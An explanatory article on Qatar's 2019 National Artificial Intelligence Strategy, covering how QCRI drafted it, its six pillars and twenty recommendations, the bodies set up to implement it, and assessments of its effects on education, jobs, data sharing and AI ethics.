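# Qatar's 2019 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy

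## How a research institute's blueprint became government policy

Qatar's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy sets out how the country should develop, buy and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, drafted it as advice to the country's leaders and released it in February 2019. The government adopted it that October. It is about twenty pages long and makes 20 recommendations under six "pillars": education, data access, employment, business, research and ethics. It was still Qatar's national AI strategy in early December 2026, although the state had by then created two successive bodies to carry out such a strategy.

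### A gas economy and its research institute

Qatar is a small peninsula on the Gulf whose economy depends mainly on natural gas. Liquefied gas brings in over 80% of its export earnings, according to *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region*, an article published in *Communications of the ACM* during the Covid-19 pandemic. Around 2.5 million people live there, according to the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar*, released by QCRI's Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence (QCAI), and only about a tenth of them are Qatari citizens. Nearly everyone else is there to work. Most working citizens outside the military and security forces hold white-collar jobs, primarily in the public sector.

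Qatar National Vision 2030, the state's long-term development plan for addressing its dependence on gas, calls for a move to a knowledge-based economy. The plan has economic, social, human and environmental pillars. QCAI calls AI indispensable to all four but gives examples for only the economic and environmental ones. It says homegrown AI and AI education would speed the growth of a knowledge-based economy, and more efficient transport would cut pollution.

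QCRI was founded in 2010 and does applied computing research, much of it on Arabic. It expected to be part of the national research effort it proposed, which gave it a reason to favor that proposal but does not make its advice wrong. The strategy recommends investment in fields where QCRI already worked and cites the institute's Arabic software as an example of what Qatar can do. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2019) said in its press release on the adoption that the decision could only help QCRI attract talent.

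### The AI race, AI+X and two roles for Qatar

The strategy starts from competition between states. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Canada, Japan and the UK aim for global leadership too. Denmark, Taiwan and South Korea have settled for spreading AI through society and meeting local needs. QCAI expects a "winner takes all" pattern in business, because software made anywhere can be sold everywhere, and concludes that excellence is necessary to take part at all.

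The drafters see two threats to Qatar. The country has staked its future on diversifying away from gas, and if AI enters every industry, a country that cannot compete in AI will struggle to diversify into anything. Software may also take over the administrative work that most citizens do. The drafters see two opportunities as well. A small, educated and well-connected population could adopt AI quickly and get more done with it, and early investment could let Qatar own some of the future "means of production" (the drafters' phrase) rather than rent them. Their reasoning is qualitative, with no estimate of the cost of not competing in AI or the return on competing. A winner-takes-all market appears to be a poor one for a small latecomer, so they propose that Qatar compete only in selected niches.

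The strategy's label for the future it describes is AI+X, where X stands for any field, such as health, entertainment, business, education or research. Ashraf Aboulnaga, a research director at QCRI, told the technology site TechTalks in *How Qatar plans to become a global leader in artificial intelligence* that the term adapts "CS+X", computer scientists' earlier label for the idea that computer science can be combined with any other discipline. The idea is that AI matters less as an industry of its own than as a part of all the others, which is why the strategy has chapters on schools and jobs as well as on laboratories.

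The strategy therefore gives Qatar two roles, as a producer and a consumer of AI. As a producer, Qatar must become able to build world-class AI applications in areas of national interest and have a business environment in which AI drives innovation. As an "efficient consumer", it needs educated citizens, sound laws and ethical guidelines to make good use of AI developed elsewhere. The producer role applies where local needs, a special Qatari advantage or the need for local control justify building at home; in other cases Qatar may buy. *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* described the balance more explicitly, and expected the country to remain a net importer of AI for the foreseeable future. On that view, the consumer role is the larger one, though the strategy's language of races, leadership and role models mostly fits the producer role.

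### The six pillars and their names

The document's chapters, the diagram in its executive summary, and the university's press release each use different names for the pillars, which can give the impression of several strategies.

| Pillar | Chapter title | Summary diagram | Press release | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Race for Talent in the "AI+X" Era | Race for Talent | Talent | 4 |
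| Data access | Data Access is Paramount | Data and Computing Infrastructure | Data Access | 3 |
| Employment | The Changing Landscape of Employment | AI Augmented Jobs | Employment | 2 |
| Business | New Business and Economic Opportunities | Knowledge Economy | Wealth Creation | 4 |
| Research | Qatar – AI + X Focus Areas | AI+X Future | Embracing an AI + X Future | 3 |
| Ethics | Ethics and public policy | Ethics and Governance of AI | Thought Leadership in AI Ethics | 4 |

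Most of the differences are in wording, but the diagram also moves some content. It puts computing infrastructure beside data, while the chapters cover it under business. It also attaches "strict data-residency requirements" to that infrastructure, meaning that data would have to stay inside the country. None of the 20 recommendations includes this condition.

### From advice to adoption

QCAI released the text on 7 February 2019. *QCAI releases National AI Strategy for Qatar* (Chauhan, 2019) described it as a blueprint for a "potential" national strategy, meant to inform and advise the leadership. QCRI, which had a joint AI project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented the proposals to the heads of local companies at a round table in Doha. TechTalks reported that, in the months before the government decided, QCAI still hoped the blueprint "or a variation of it" would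 become national policy.

Jassim bin Saif Al-Sulaiti, the Minister of Transport and Communications, announced the strategy's adoption on 29 October 2019 at QITCOM, the country's largest information technology conference. Some accounts give the date as 30 October, including *Qatar plots its AI future* (Araz, 2020), an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington. The confusion probably comes from the press, since *Qatar's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy launched at QITCOM* (Kumar, 2019) was published on 30 October and dates the announcement to "yesterday".

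Accounts of who wrote the strategy differ. The minister said "we have developed" it in collaboration with QCRI and experts from international universities, and called it the first strategy that a government and a research institute had produced together. QCRI's executive director, Ahmed Elmagarmid, told Gulf Times (2019) that the institute was honoured to have "our blueprint accepted". Digital Watch's *Qatar's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2019)*, an entry in an online catalogue of digital policy, credits only the ministry. QCRI's text had been public for more than eight months when the minister took it up, which supports the institute's account.

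The adoption had little legal effect. A minister adopted the strategy in a speech, and neither the newspaper reports nor the university's press release mentions a law, decree or Cabinet decision that gave it legal force. The document imposes no duties on companies or ministries. The minister's speech gave it political standing, so officials could from then on cite it as the state's position.

The government seems to have changed little of the blueprint. Five of the six chapter titles that TechTalks quoted from it reappear unchanged in the adopted version, and the sixth, "Qatar – The AI + X Nation", was shortened to "AI + X Focus Areas". A more substantive change concerns the workforce. The February proposals, as Chauhan summarized them, included a government-appointed task force to study how AI would affect Qatar's workforce and plan for the changes. The adopted text has no task force. Its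 two recommendations on employment concern incentives for businesses and training for citizens, and QCRI itself later carried out a study of the workforce. Although the document was now national policy, its conclusion still refers to "the proposed strategy" and includes an appeal to the leadership to act on it.

### Twenty recommendations without a budget

The strategy's origin as a research institute's blueprint shows in its lack of a budget, timetable or numerical targets. The conclusion calls for "significant investments" in education and retraining but gives no sum. Most recommendations begin with a bare verb (develop, design, build, provide) or with "Qatar should", so it is rarely clear which ministry would have to act. A few are partial exceptions. One would create a data strategy office. Another is to use the 2022 football World Cup to collect data and test ideas, which amounts to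 a deadline. A third is to work out how many science and engineering specialists Qatar needs, which calls for a target without setting one.

The drafters knew of firmer commitments elsewhere, and in an endnote they praise Finland's plan to teach the basics of AI to 1% of its population. The United Arab Emirates was pursuing a strategy with an end date, the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) compared the AI strategies of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. They found that the Emirati strategy was backed by a government office for AI, an AI Council and a university devoted to AI, founded in 2019. They concluded that Qatar's strategy acknowledges the need for government, business and universities to work together but "lacks concrete implementation mechanisms".

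A second comparison reached a similar result on training. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) scored the six strategies with TF-IDF, a measure that gives a term more weight the more often it occurs in one document and the fewer other documents contain it. On training and retraining, the UAE scored 0.42 and Saudi Arabia 0.41, which the study links to explicit commitments such as graduate scholarships. Qatar and the other three states scored between 0.25 and 0.38, and the study describes their strategies as "rich in rhetoric, sparer in concrete targets". Counting words is a reasonable way to assess whether a text lacks targets, but it cannot show what a government did afterwards.

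Albous and colleagues are more favorable to Qatar on another point, but with weaker evidence. They treat the use of AI in online government services such as Metrash and Hukoomi as proof that the policy was working. But the strategy lists both as services that already existed in 2019 and proposes adding AI to them, so their existence is not evidence that the strategy was implemented. That would require showing which AI functions the government added later, and why.

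A short advisory text still had some advantages. A research institute cannot commit a ministry's money, so any budget figures it published would have been guesses. The drafters described the pillars as a framework for organising later action plans and investments, which reasonably left spending decisions to those who controlled the budgets. Detailed targets based on the AI of 2019 would also have become outdated. That year Stephan Vogel, another QCRI research director, told TechTalks that an algorithm able to detect lung cancer cannot play chess. General-purpose models have since made that picture of narrow, single-task AI out of date, while broad aims such as better Arabic language technology remain relevant. The case for a short text does depend on somebody writing the action plan, however, and the drafters had warned the leadership to move before it was too late.

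### Who was to carry it out

*An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* gave the first sign of a follow-up. It reported that the government was forming an "implementation and oversight council" to organise AI work around the strategy's recommendations. Members would come from all arms of government, from universities and research institutes, and from civil society.

The resulting committee was narrower. According to Gulf Times' *Committee to help implement Qatar Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Cabinet approved a draft decision to create an eleven-member Artificial Intelligence Committee at the Ministry of Transport and Communications. The ministry would hold three seats, including the chair, and a QCRI representative would be vice-president. The other seats would go to the ministries of interior, education and commerce, a science park, Hamad Bin Khalifa University, the national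 research fund and the state development bank, with none for civil society. Gulf Times also reported that the Cabinet approved a draft with much the same duties in mid-2021, and Cabinet Decision No. 10 of 2021 established the committee.

The committee's members were not appointed until 2022. By then the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) had taken over AI policy from the transport ministry, and it made the appointments, with Hassan Jassim Al Sayed as chairman, as MCIT's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee* records. Qatar University had been added to the bodies represented on the committee. QCRI was no longer listed under its own name, although its parent, Hamad Bin Khalifa University, was, so the institute that wrote the strategy may have lost its reserved place in carrying out the strategy.

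MCIT's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee Holds Its First Meeting* (2022) is dated 20 November 2022, three years after the strategy was adopted and the day the World Cup opened in Qatar. The committee therefore met too late to plan the strategy's only recommendation with a date, which concerned AI at the tournament, though other agencies may have worked on it. The members reviewed the strategy and agreed to develop an implementation plan, with a roadmap of programmes and initiatives. The 2019 text had left this plan for others to write.

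No such plan appears to be public. MCIT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, a later page on the ministry's website, gives the committee seven duties, including preparing periodic reports on progress in implementing the strategy. Yet the only documents MCIT lists under the committee's name are two sets of guidelines on AI ethics and the 2019 strategy. The lack of published reports does not prove that the committee is inactive, and it may well report to the Cabinet in private, but outsiders have no official account of which recommendations the government considers done. The IMF credits Qatar with "moving relatively early" on AI, which is true of the strategy, but the arrangements for carrying it out were slow to follow.

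The next body, a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence inside MCIT, took just as long to establish. The Cabinet approved a draft resolution to create it on 3 September 2025, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar Cabinet approves draft resolution establishing National Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That autumn, the minister for Cabinet affairs, Ibrahim bin Ali Al Mohannadi, described it as an incubator for AI research and projects and a hub to help government bodies adopt the technology, according to the business news site Zawya. Qatar's ruler, Sheikh Tamim, did not ratify the measure until 19 October 2026, when it became Cabinet Decision No. 34 of that year. The centre has three departments and reports directly to MCIT's minister, according to Gulf Times' *MCIT to reorganise structure* (2026), and the same decision creates a department for digital training.

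The centre has broader powers than the committee. Its duties, as reported in Arabic by Al-Arab's *«الاتصالات»: إنشاء المركز الوطني للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), include "preparing" the national AI strategy and following up its implementation. It will also develop regulation and policy, build AI platforms and give other agencies technical support. A strategy written there would come from the ministry that has to carry it out. The word "preparing" suggests that the government expects a new strategy, but none had appeared by early December 2026. Despite its name, the "Artificial Intelligence for Qatar" programme of February 2026 is a joint fund for research partnerships rather than a strategy (Johnson, 2026, *Qatar unveils national AI programme to accelerate research and economic growth*). It is also unclear what will happen to the committee, whose work the centre largely duplicates.

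Newer plans now accompany the 2019 strategy. The Third National Development Strategy, which covers 2024 to 2030, is the last stage of Qatar National Vision 2030. It includes numerical targets, and Al Mohannadi cited one of 90% for digital transformation. The Cabinet works with the National Planning Council to keep each sector's policy in line with the plan. Digital Agenda 2030 is MCIT's own programme for the digital economy and digital government. The minister of communications, Mohammed bin Ali al-Mannai, presented the new centre as support for these two plans. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from Qatar's International Media Office, still describes the six pillars as the national AI strategy, but names the Third National Development Strategy as the guide for the state's use of AI. An AI project launched since 2024 may therefore get its funding and deadline from one of the newer plans,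 even if it does exactly what the 2019 strategy recommended.

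## Education, talent and jobs

The strategy's first pillar is education, because the skills needed to build AI or even use it well are scarce everywhere. Its third pillar, employment, deals with citizens whose office jobs AI could change or replace.

### Learning to use AI and when to overrule it

QCAI wanted every level of schooling and every discipline to include AI. AI systems typically give recommendations as probabilities, so younger pupils would learn the basics of making decisions under uncertainty. If a system gives an 80% chance of a disease, for example, someone still has to weigh the harm of treating a healthy patient against the harm of missing a sick one. Pupils would also learn to reject AI advice that clearly conflicts with common sense. Older students would study the technical and philosophical sides of AI, and teachers would take their own courses.

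University computing departments would prepare students for careers in AI, and other departments would teach its use in their own subjects. Some degrees, such as one in AI-based medicine, would include apprenticeships in which students worked with researchers and businesses on applications that Qatar needs. Boot camps would retrain workers, especially those whose jobs AI could replace. Fast-track residency permits would bring in foreign specialists. *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* describes these permits mainly as a short-term measure and gradual curriculum change as the lasting solution.

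### Schools, degrees and foreign specialists by 2026

The first recommendation is to develop a project-based school curriculum for the age of AI and to estimate how many science and engineering specialists Qatar needs. The education ministry has acted on the curriculum. Pupils now progress from basic use of technology through programming and algorithms to AI, robotics and cybersecurity, according to Gulf Times' *New Qatari curricula eyes blending future skills with identity* (2026). The ministry also redeveloped the information technology subject in 2025–26.

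The curriculum changes for 2026–27 put more emphasis on AI and data science, but secondary schools offer the new material as self-study courses that lead to digital certificates, rather than as a taught subject (Qatar Living, *What’s changing in the national school curriculum for 2026–27?*, 2026). The ministry's partners are the non-profit Injaz Qatar for AI and Cisco Academy for data science. Parents interviewed for Adly's *Qatar’s new curriculum turns focus on future-ready skills* (2026) welcomed the changes but said that success would depend on qualified teachers. One wanted students to learn to question and verify what AI tools produce. That is a stronger safeguard than the strategy's appeal to common sense, because a chatbot's mistakes are often plausible.

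A separate AI Skills Programme uses material from the Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind. It aims to reach 300 teachers and more than 15,000 students (Adly, 2026, *MoEHE, Injaz Qatar expand AI programme across govt schools*), about a tenth of the 154,564 students in government schools. In November 2026 the state also launched a Smart Assistant for grades 4 to 12, built with the American company Scale AI. It offers guided conversations, exercises and feedback in six subjects (Lamari, 2026, *Qatar brings AI into classrooms, campuses*). The assistant uses AI to teach the existing curriculum rather than to teach students about AI.

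The estimate of the scientists and engineers an AI economy needs is harder to find. Digital Agenda 2030 aims to create about 26,000 jobs in information and communications technology, a field in which Qatar had some 21,000 specialists in 2024, according to MCIT's *Qatar Digital Academy* (2024). This is a jobs target for one sector, not an estimate of the specialists needed for AI, so the first recommendation has been partly carried out. Officials link the school programmes to Qatar National Vision 2030 and do not credit the 2019 strategy in any of these accounts.

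It remains unclear whether any Qatari degree now includes the apprenticeship described in the strategy. The government has added a digital transformation programme to its scholarships for 2026–27, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Qatar Launches AI-Focused Scholarship Program to Build Future Digital Workforce*, but a scholarship pays for study and need not include an apprenticeship.

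Qatar has partly carried out the third recommendation, to promote research and entrepreneurship in AI. QCRI has turned some of its technology, including Arabic speech translation and fake-news detection, into start-ups, and its researchers can take "entrepreneurial leave" to develop them, according to *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region*. The research fund of February 2026 adds public money. The recommendation's goal is a "vibrant" ecosystem, but it includes no way to measure one.

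The fourth, on attracting foreign talent, is also partly carried out. A fast-track visa for foreign experts was still "being introduced" in January 2025, more than five years after the government adopted the strategy that proposed one, according to Yuan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Qatar*, a staff paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Qatar still needs the talent. An MCIT director, Duha al-Buhendi, said the country was short of qualified people, not jobs, according to Gulf Times' *MCIT presents Qatar's Digital Agenda 2030*.

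### Clerks and nurses

The employment chapter begins with an estimate by Oxford researchers that over 40% of American jobs were at risk of automation. QCAI expected Qatar's experience to differ because of how jobs are distributed among its workers. In 2016, 23% of working Qatari men and 28% of working Qatari women held clerical posts, the kind of single-skill office jobs that QCAI considered easiest to automate.

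QCAI's main example of a better outcome is nursing. International standards call for one nurse for every one to six patients, depending on the treatment. Software and machines could check patients' vital signs and deliver medication, and QCAI expected them to make fewer mistakes. Nurses would keep the part of the job that depends on human contact, and Qatari residents could train for that work. Each nurse could then care for more patients, which would help Qatar's medical tourism industry grow.

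The nursing example depends on growth in patient numbers. If each nurse can care for twice as many patients but patient numbers stay the same, the hospital needs half as many nurses. QCAI assumes that medical tourism will supply the extra patients. Clerical work in a ministry has no obvious similar source of demand.

### QCRI's estimate of tasks open to AI

A year after the strategy's adoption, QCRI tried to measure how much of the country's work AI could do. The researchers presented the resulting paper, the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Qatarʼs Labor Market*, as a way to help policymakers respond to automation. They assumed that patents show what technology can do, and that AI can probably do a task if the task's description resembles AI patents.

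The team first collected over three million US patents, about half of them related to AI. They then took descriptions of more than 20,000 tasks in over 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. To compare the two, they used word embeddings, which represented each word as a list of 300 numbers. Software calculates the numbers based on which words appear near each other in large amounts of text, so words with similar meanings get similar lists. Adding the lists for the words in a sentence gives a rough representation of the sentence, which a computer can use to measure how close a task is to a patent.

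Patent offices also give each patent codes for its field of technology. The team trained a model to predict these codes from a patent's embedding, and the right code was among its top five predictions in over 90% of cases. The team then ran the model on the O*NET tasks as if they were patents. A task's score was the total probability that the model assigned to AI-related codes. Each job's score, between 0 and 1, was a weighted average of its task scores, and the team used Qatar's labor force surveys to combine the job scores by industry.

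The study concluded that AI could automate 46.5% of the tasks in Qatar's jobs. It also applied an earlier method, developed by Michael Webb at Stanford, which gave a figure of 39.4%.

The study also converted its scores into full-time jobs, and estimated that AI could do work equivalent to 670,064 jobs held by foreigners and 49,764 held by Qataris. These figures don't predict how many people would lose their jobs. If AI could do half the work of each of two clerks, the study would count one full-time job, even if both clerks stayed employed. The researchers called full automation "neither likely, nor desirable".

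The foreign total is larger mainly because there are far more foreign workers. Qatar's labor force was about 2.13 million in 2022, and 94.4% of it was foreign, according to *Evaluating the Economic Feasibility of Labor Replacement Through Robotics and Automation* (Eldakruri and Senyurek, 2025). Based on those numbers, the study's totals equal about a third of foreigners' work and 42% of Qataris'. The combined share is about 34%, well below the headline figure of 46.5%. The most likely explanation is that the headline figure gives too little weight to the low-scoring manual jobs that most foreigners do.

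The score measures how closely a task's description resembles an AI patent, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that AI can do half the task. A patent does not prove that a product works or that anybody can afford it. The task descriptions come from the United States, where a job may involve different work from a job with the same title in Qatar. The score also does not distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks that it would help a person do better.

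The study also came before large language models were in general use, and its measure, based on existing patents, could not reflect them. It rated preparing materials for class activities as having very low potential for AI, but the Smart Assistant of 2026 gives teachers tools for planning lessons and preparing assignments. The estimate is best read as early evidence that office work was more exposed than manual work, and its exact percentages deserve little weight.

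### The IMF's estimate and the claim of a mild trade-off

Yuan's paper for the IMF classifies whole occupations instead of tasks, so its percentages are not comparable with QCRI's. The classification is based on how exposed an occupation is to AI and how "complementary" AI is to it, meaning how likely AI is to make the worker more productive. High exposure with low complementarity implies a risk of replacement.

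In 2023 about 37% of Qatar's workforce held jobs highly exposed to AI, up 18 percentage points from 2014. Roughly three-quarters of those jobs were also highly complementary to AI, meaning that AI is more likely to help the workers than replace them, compared with 45% in advanced economies. Yuan concludes that AI offers Qatar more opportunities than risks.

About 93% of Qatari workers held exposed jobs, compared with 33% of foreigners. The paper puts 35% of Qataris' jobs at risk of replacement, but this must be a share of their exposed jobs, because the paper describes the other 65% that way. That is about 33% of all Qatari workers, compared with roughly 9% of the whole workforce. Most of the Qataris at risk are clerks.

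These figures help to test a claim in *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region*, a paper by the people who wrote the strategy. It argues that the trade-off between AI and jobs "will not be that stark" in Qatar, because most Qataris are "overeducated and underemployed" and would be relatively easy to retrain. Graduates who do routine paperwork might well benefit if AI took it over.

The claim does not fit the people most at risk. According to Yuan, 75% of Qatari clerks hold a secondary degree, which does not make them overqualified for clerical work. The strategy reported that nearly 40% of economically active Qataris had a university education, so graduates were a minority. Underemployment may even make the IMF's figures too optimistic, because Yuan's method places all managers, professionals and technicians in the safer group, and a "professional" who spends the day on routine paperwork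 faces much the same risk as a clerk.

QCRI's labor study gave another reason to expect a mild trade-off between growth and equality. It described a conflict as unlikely because foreigners make up 95% of the workforce and turn over quickly. This may be true for the Qatari state, which would have few unemployed foreigners to support, but foreigners who lost their jobs would still bear the loss after returning home.

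The state can also protect Qatari clerks, over 80% of whom work in the public sector. So far it seems to be using AI to save its employees time. In the first phase of a government programme for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, more than 9,000 active users saved over 240,000 working hours, according to The Peninsula. At about 1,800 hours a year, that equals some 130 full-time jobs, or about 0.3% of QCRI's 49,764. The trade-off may therefore stay mild as long as the government is willing to keep paying people whose tasks AI has taken over, though it would then give up part of the savings that make automation attractive.

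### Does cheap labor discourage automation?

QCAI also argued that Qatari employers sacrifice long-term efficiency for short-term savings by importing workers from poorer countries, often for less than an AI system would cost, instead of adopting AI. The strategy therefore recommends paying businesses to adopt it.

The economic reasoning is sound. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) sets out a general model, not specific to Qatar, in which a firm chooses the cheaper way to get a task done to the same standard. Suppose that a worker needs one hour and earns a wage of w. With AI, the firm pays a computing cost c, and a person spends a fraction v of an hour checking and correcting the result. AI is the cheaper choice when

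c < (1 − v) × w

If checking the AI's output takes a fifth of an hour, replacing an hour of work at a $20 wage saves money when computing costs less than $16. At a $2 wage, computing must cost less than $1.60. Low wages therefore discourage automation, but less so as computing gets cheaper.

The argument for replacing cheap imported labor with AI fits some jobs much better than others. Construction employs about 44% of Qatar's foreign workers, and software alone can do little of their work. Many of the lowest-paid jobs would take robots to automate. The clerks whose tasks AI can do are often citizens rather than foreign workers on low pay.

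Eldakruri and Senyurek simulated the spread of robots in Qatar up to 2030. They found that robots could displace 3.2% of the workforce, or about 68,000 people, almost all of them foreign. When they assumed that robots cost 20% less, displacement rose to 4.1%. They judged the change "economically viable", which seems to contradict QCAI.

The study is too weak to settle the matter. It never compares the cost of a robot with the cost of the worker it would replace. The labor demand equation, as printed, implies that firms want more workers when wages rise relative to the price of robots, which is backwards. The paper also gives displacement in logistics as 2.1% in one place and 19.2% in another. It does point to barriers other than wages, including dust and heat that raise the maintenance costs of outdoor robots by 40%. QCAI's argument remains plausible for manual work, but nobody has tested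 it properly.

The recommendation on incentives has been partly carried out, though the evidence for this is thin. In 2024 the government announced a $2.5 billion package for investment in AI and digital innovation. MCIT also runs a programme to help small firms go digital, but the two sessions that MCIT (2025) describes offered training in Microsoft software and no money. The recommendation was meant to reward firms for choosing AI over low-paid labor, and neither measure appears to do so.

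### Training the workforce

The last recommendation is to train Qatari citizens to manage, build and invest in AI. The state has been most active in training, although the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The National Skilling Program, run by MCIT and Microsoft, aimed to train 50,000 people in digital skills by 2025. Microsoft (2022) reported more than 13,000 trained and certified in the first 18 months of the partnership. *Qatar Case Study* (2025), by the contractor TeKnowledge, reports over 20,000 participants since 2021 at the Digital Center of Excellence, the program's training center in Doha. MCIT had counted only 7,000 participating employees there between 2022 and September 2024. The totals may cover different groups, but all are far below 50,000.

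In September 2026 MCIT and Google Cloud announced another target of 50,000, this time for 2030. *Qatar teams up with Google to skill 50,000 for the AI age* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that the target is for training "seats". One person can fill several seats, so the number of people trained could be much lower. Google had trained more than 12,000 people in Qatar over the previous five years.

Other schemes focus on the civil service. MCIT's Qatar Digital Academy trained 1,297 government employees in the first half of 2024, 633 of them Qatari. Its courses covered a range of digital skills, including AI. Two later programmes focus on AI. ALIF, which MCIT launched with Scale AI, teaches government employees practical AI skills, according to *World Summit AI* (2025) from the state news agency, QNA. A three-day course in France taught 24 leaders from 17 government bodies to choose and plan AI projects,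 according to Gulf Times' *MCIT wraps up AI Executive Leadership Programme* (2026).

This recommendation has been partly carried out. The programmes cover managing AI and, to some extent, building it, but none teaches citizens to invest in it. The larger totals also do not separate Qataris from foreigners or AI from other digital skills. QCRI had planned a more personal service, a website called AI Together. According to *Impact of AI on Qatar's Job Market* (Chauhan, 2020), workers would enter their job descriptions, see how exposed their work was to AI and get a suggested course of study. The website could have directed training to the clerks who need it most. The published participant numbers do not show how many clerks the existing courses have reached.

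## Data sharing, privacy and AI ethics

AI specialists need data to train their systems, and a country as small as Qatar has little of it. The strategy's second pillar is about collecting more data and sharing it more widely. The sixth is about the harm AI could do, including to the people whose data it uses, so the two sometimes conflict.

### Why Qatar lacks data

Modern AI models need huge numbers of examples, such as medical records, purchases and recordings of speech, and a small population produces fewer of them. QCAI argued that Qatar, like most countries, could not develop AI products for export without more data sharing across borders.

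Developers also cannot access much of the data that Qatar does have. Organisations withhold it because it is worth money and because sharing it could violate their users' privacy. QCAI considered both concerns justified, but thought Qatar's size would help, because the administration of a small state is closely connected and can more easily agree on common rules for sharing.

Qatar's 2019 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy recommended a data strategy office that would teach government bodies and businesses how to use data, and write guidelines to encourage owners to share it. The guidelines would set out the obligations of those who receive the data, and the state could make them mandatory for its own bodies. The strategy also recommended that Qatar lead a diplomatic effort to pool data among countries with small populations, which it said nobody had tried.

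The last recommendation on data is to combine and organise the data Qatar already collects so that developers can reuse it. This data is more useful than its volume suggests because people from over eighty countries live in Qatar. QCAI thought that it could build a medical translation system for their languages and export it.

The pooling proposal is the most ambitious of the three. *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* compared it to the Doha round of world trade talks, which Qatar hosted in 2001. Those talks stalled, which makes them a discouraging precedent. The article's other example is a World Health Organization trial of Covid-19 treatments, which gathered data on over 12,000 patients in 30 countries. The trial is good evidence that countries will share data in an emergency, but they may be less willing to share it to help each other's companies.

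Araz read the proposal more modestly, as a call for digital trade pacts. The United Arab Emirates had signed an AI agreement with India in 2018, partly to help the two countries exchange datasets. A partner of India's size adds far more data than a small one. Ten countries of Qatar's size would have only 25 million people between them, so their pool would be most useful for data that large countries lack.

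### Bias, opacity and a transplant list

The ethics chapter begins with two problems: AI systems pick up biases from their training data, and people often cannot tell how a system reached its output. *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* later gave the example of American models for setting jail sentences, which amplified racial bias even without information about race.

QCAI gives the example of an algorithm that decides which patients should receive scarce organs for transplant. If the algorithm relies purely on data, it may favor patients who are likely to live longest, and so rank them mainly by age, although nobody chose that rule. QCAI therefore wanted AI systems to be explainable, meaning that someone could describe their output in plain language.

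An explanation would help doctors discover the age rule, but they would still have to judge whether it is fair. Some people would defend giving organs to those who will benefit from them longest. QCAI's definition of explainability also looks too weak today. A chatbot can describe any decision in plain language, but the description may not match how the system reached the decision.

The chapter makes four recommendations:

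- The government should set the level of explainability required for different types of decisions. A transplant list presumably needs a fuller explanation than a film recommendation.
- It should build on its existing guidelines on privacy and data sharing. The chapter suggests the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a template.
- It should develop a framework for AI ethics and governance, covering sensitive areas such as policing, courts, health and warfare.
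- The framework should be consistent with both Qatari social, cultural and religious norms and international guidelines, and Qatar should emerge as a leading proponent of AI.

An endnote supports the use of local norms by citing a study in *Nature*, which found that views on how AI should behave vary between cultures. The strategy does not specify what Qatar should do when its norms conflict with international guidelines.

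### Conflicts within the strategy

The executive summary mentions strict data residency next to its proposal to pool data with other small countries. If every member of the pool had the same residency rule, none of them could send its data abroad. Each country could instead train a shared model on its own data and pass on only the model, or the residency rule could apply only to sensitive data, but the strategy mentions neither option.

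The strategy's summary proposes a new barrier to the flow of data between countries. *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* later warns about such barriers but does not mention this proposal, and the drafters do not seem to have addressed the conflict. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), under Qatar's privacy law organisations should not restrict the flow of personal data across borders unless the processing is unlawful or could seriously damage the data or someone's privacy.

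Broad sharing also conflicts with privacy. QCAI proposed that sharing rules follow the privacy law and set obligations for recipients. This helps with careless handling but not with reuse. The strategy encourages developers to repurpose data, whereas the GDPR generally restricts using personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Removing names may not be enough in a country with only about 250,000 citizens, where a few details can identify a person.

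The most serious conflict comes from the research chapter, which proposes using AI to analyse social media for security threats. It first refers to "publicly available data", but then recommends local systems that correlate social media with network traffic, which is not public. The chapter names no safeguards, such as court approval or a limit on how long the state may keep the data. The ethics chapter notes a growing push to treat private information as a human right, but it focuses mainly on companies that sell access to their users' data and does not discuss state surveillance.

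Neither the drafters nor officials appear to have replied to this objection. The drafters' later article discusses social media as a source of polarisation and false information, not as something for the state to monitor. The privacy law does little to resolve the problem either. Chambers reports that Article 18 exempts some government processing for national security and for preventing or investigating crime. Copying the GDPR would not close the gap, because the GDPR does not cover national security.

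### The National Planning Council's data rules

The National Planning Council, which the state created in 2024, is the closest thing Qatar has to a data strategy office. In 2025, it launched a National Data and Statistics Strategy with 128 projects over three years, according to the Government Communications Office's *National Planning Council launches National Data and Statistics Strategy*. The council had already issued national data regulations and begun work on a central data repository and a data management guide.

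The council also introduced a Qatar Data Trust Index, with 50 sub-indicators. An organisation's score combines the quality of its data with its compliance with the national data regulations, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar unveils ambitious AI-powered data & statistics strategy*. The index measures whether the data is trustworthy, although officials describe it as a measure of public trust, which would require asking people whether they trust the data.

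Qatar has partly carried out the recommendation for a data office. The council now sets common rules, which seem aimed mainly at government bodies. Official accounts of its work do not describe guidelines to encourage private companies to share data, or the obligations of those who receive it. They link the council's work to the Third National Development Strategy and do not mention the 2019 AI strategy.

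Qatar has also partly carried out the recommendation on reusing local data. The council is conducting a census entirely from administrative records, without visiting households, and expects it to produce more than 40 million data points. The Peninsula's *MCIT, NPC launch initiative to advance AI-powered decision-making* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the council and MCIT announced a system for analysing data and planning policy, built with Scale AI. MCIT says the system can combine data from different sources in one model. These projects mostly serve government planners, while the recommendation aimed to help developers create new applications. A public "datathon" in 2025 came closer to that aim.

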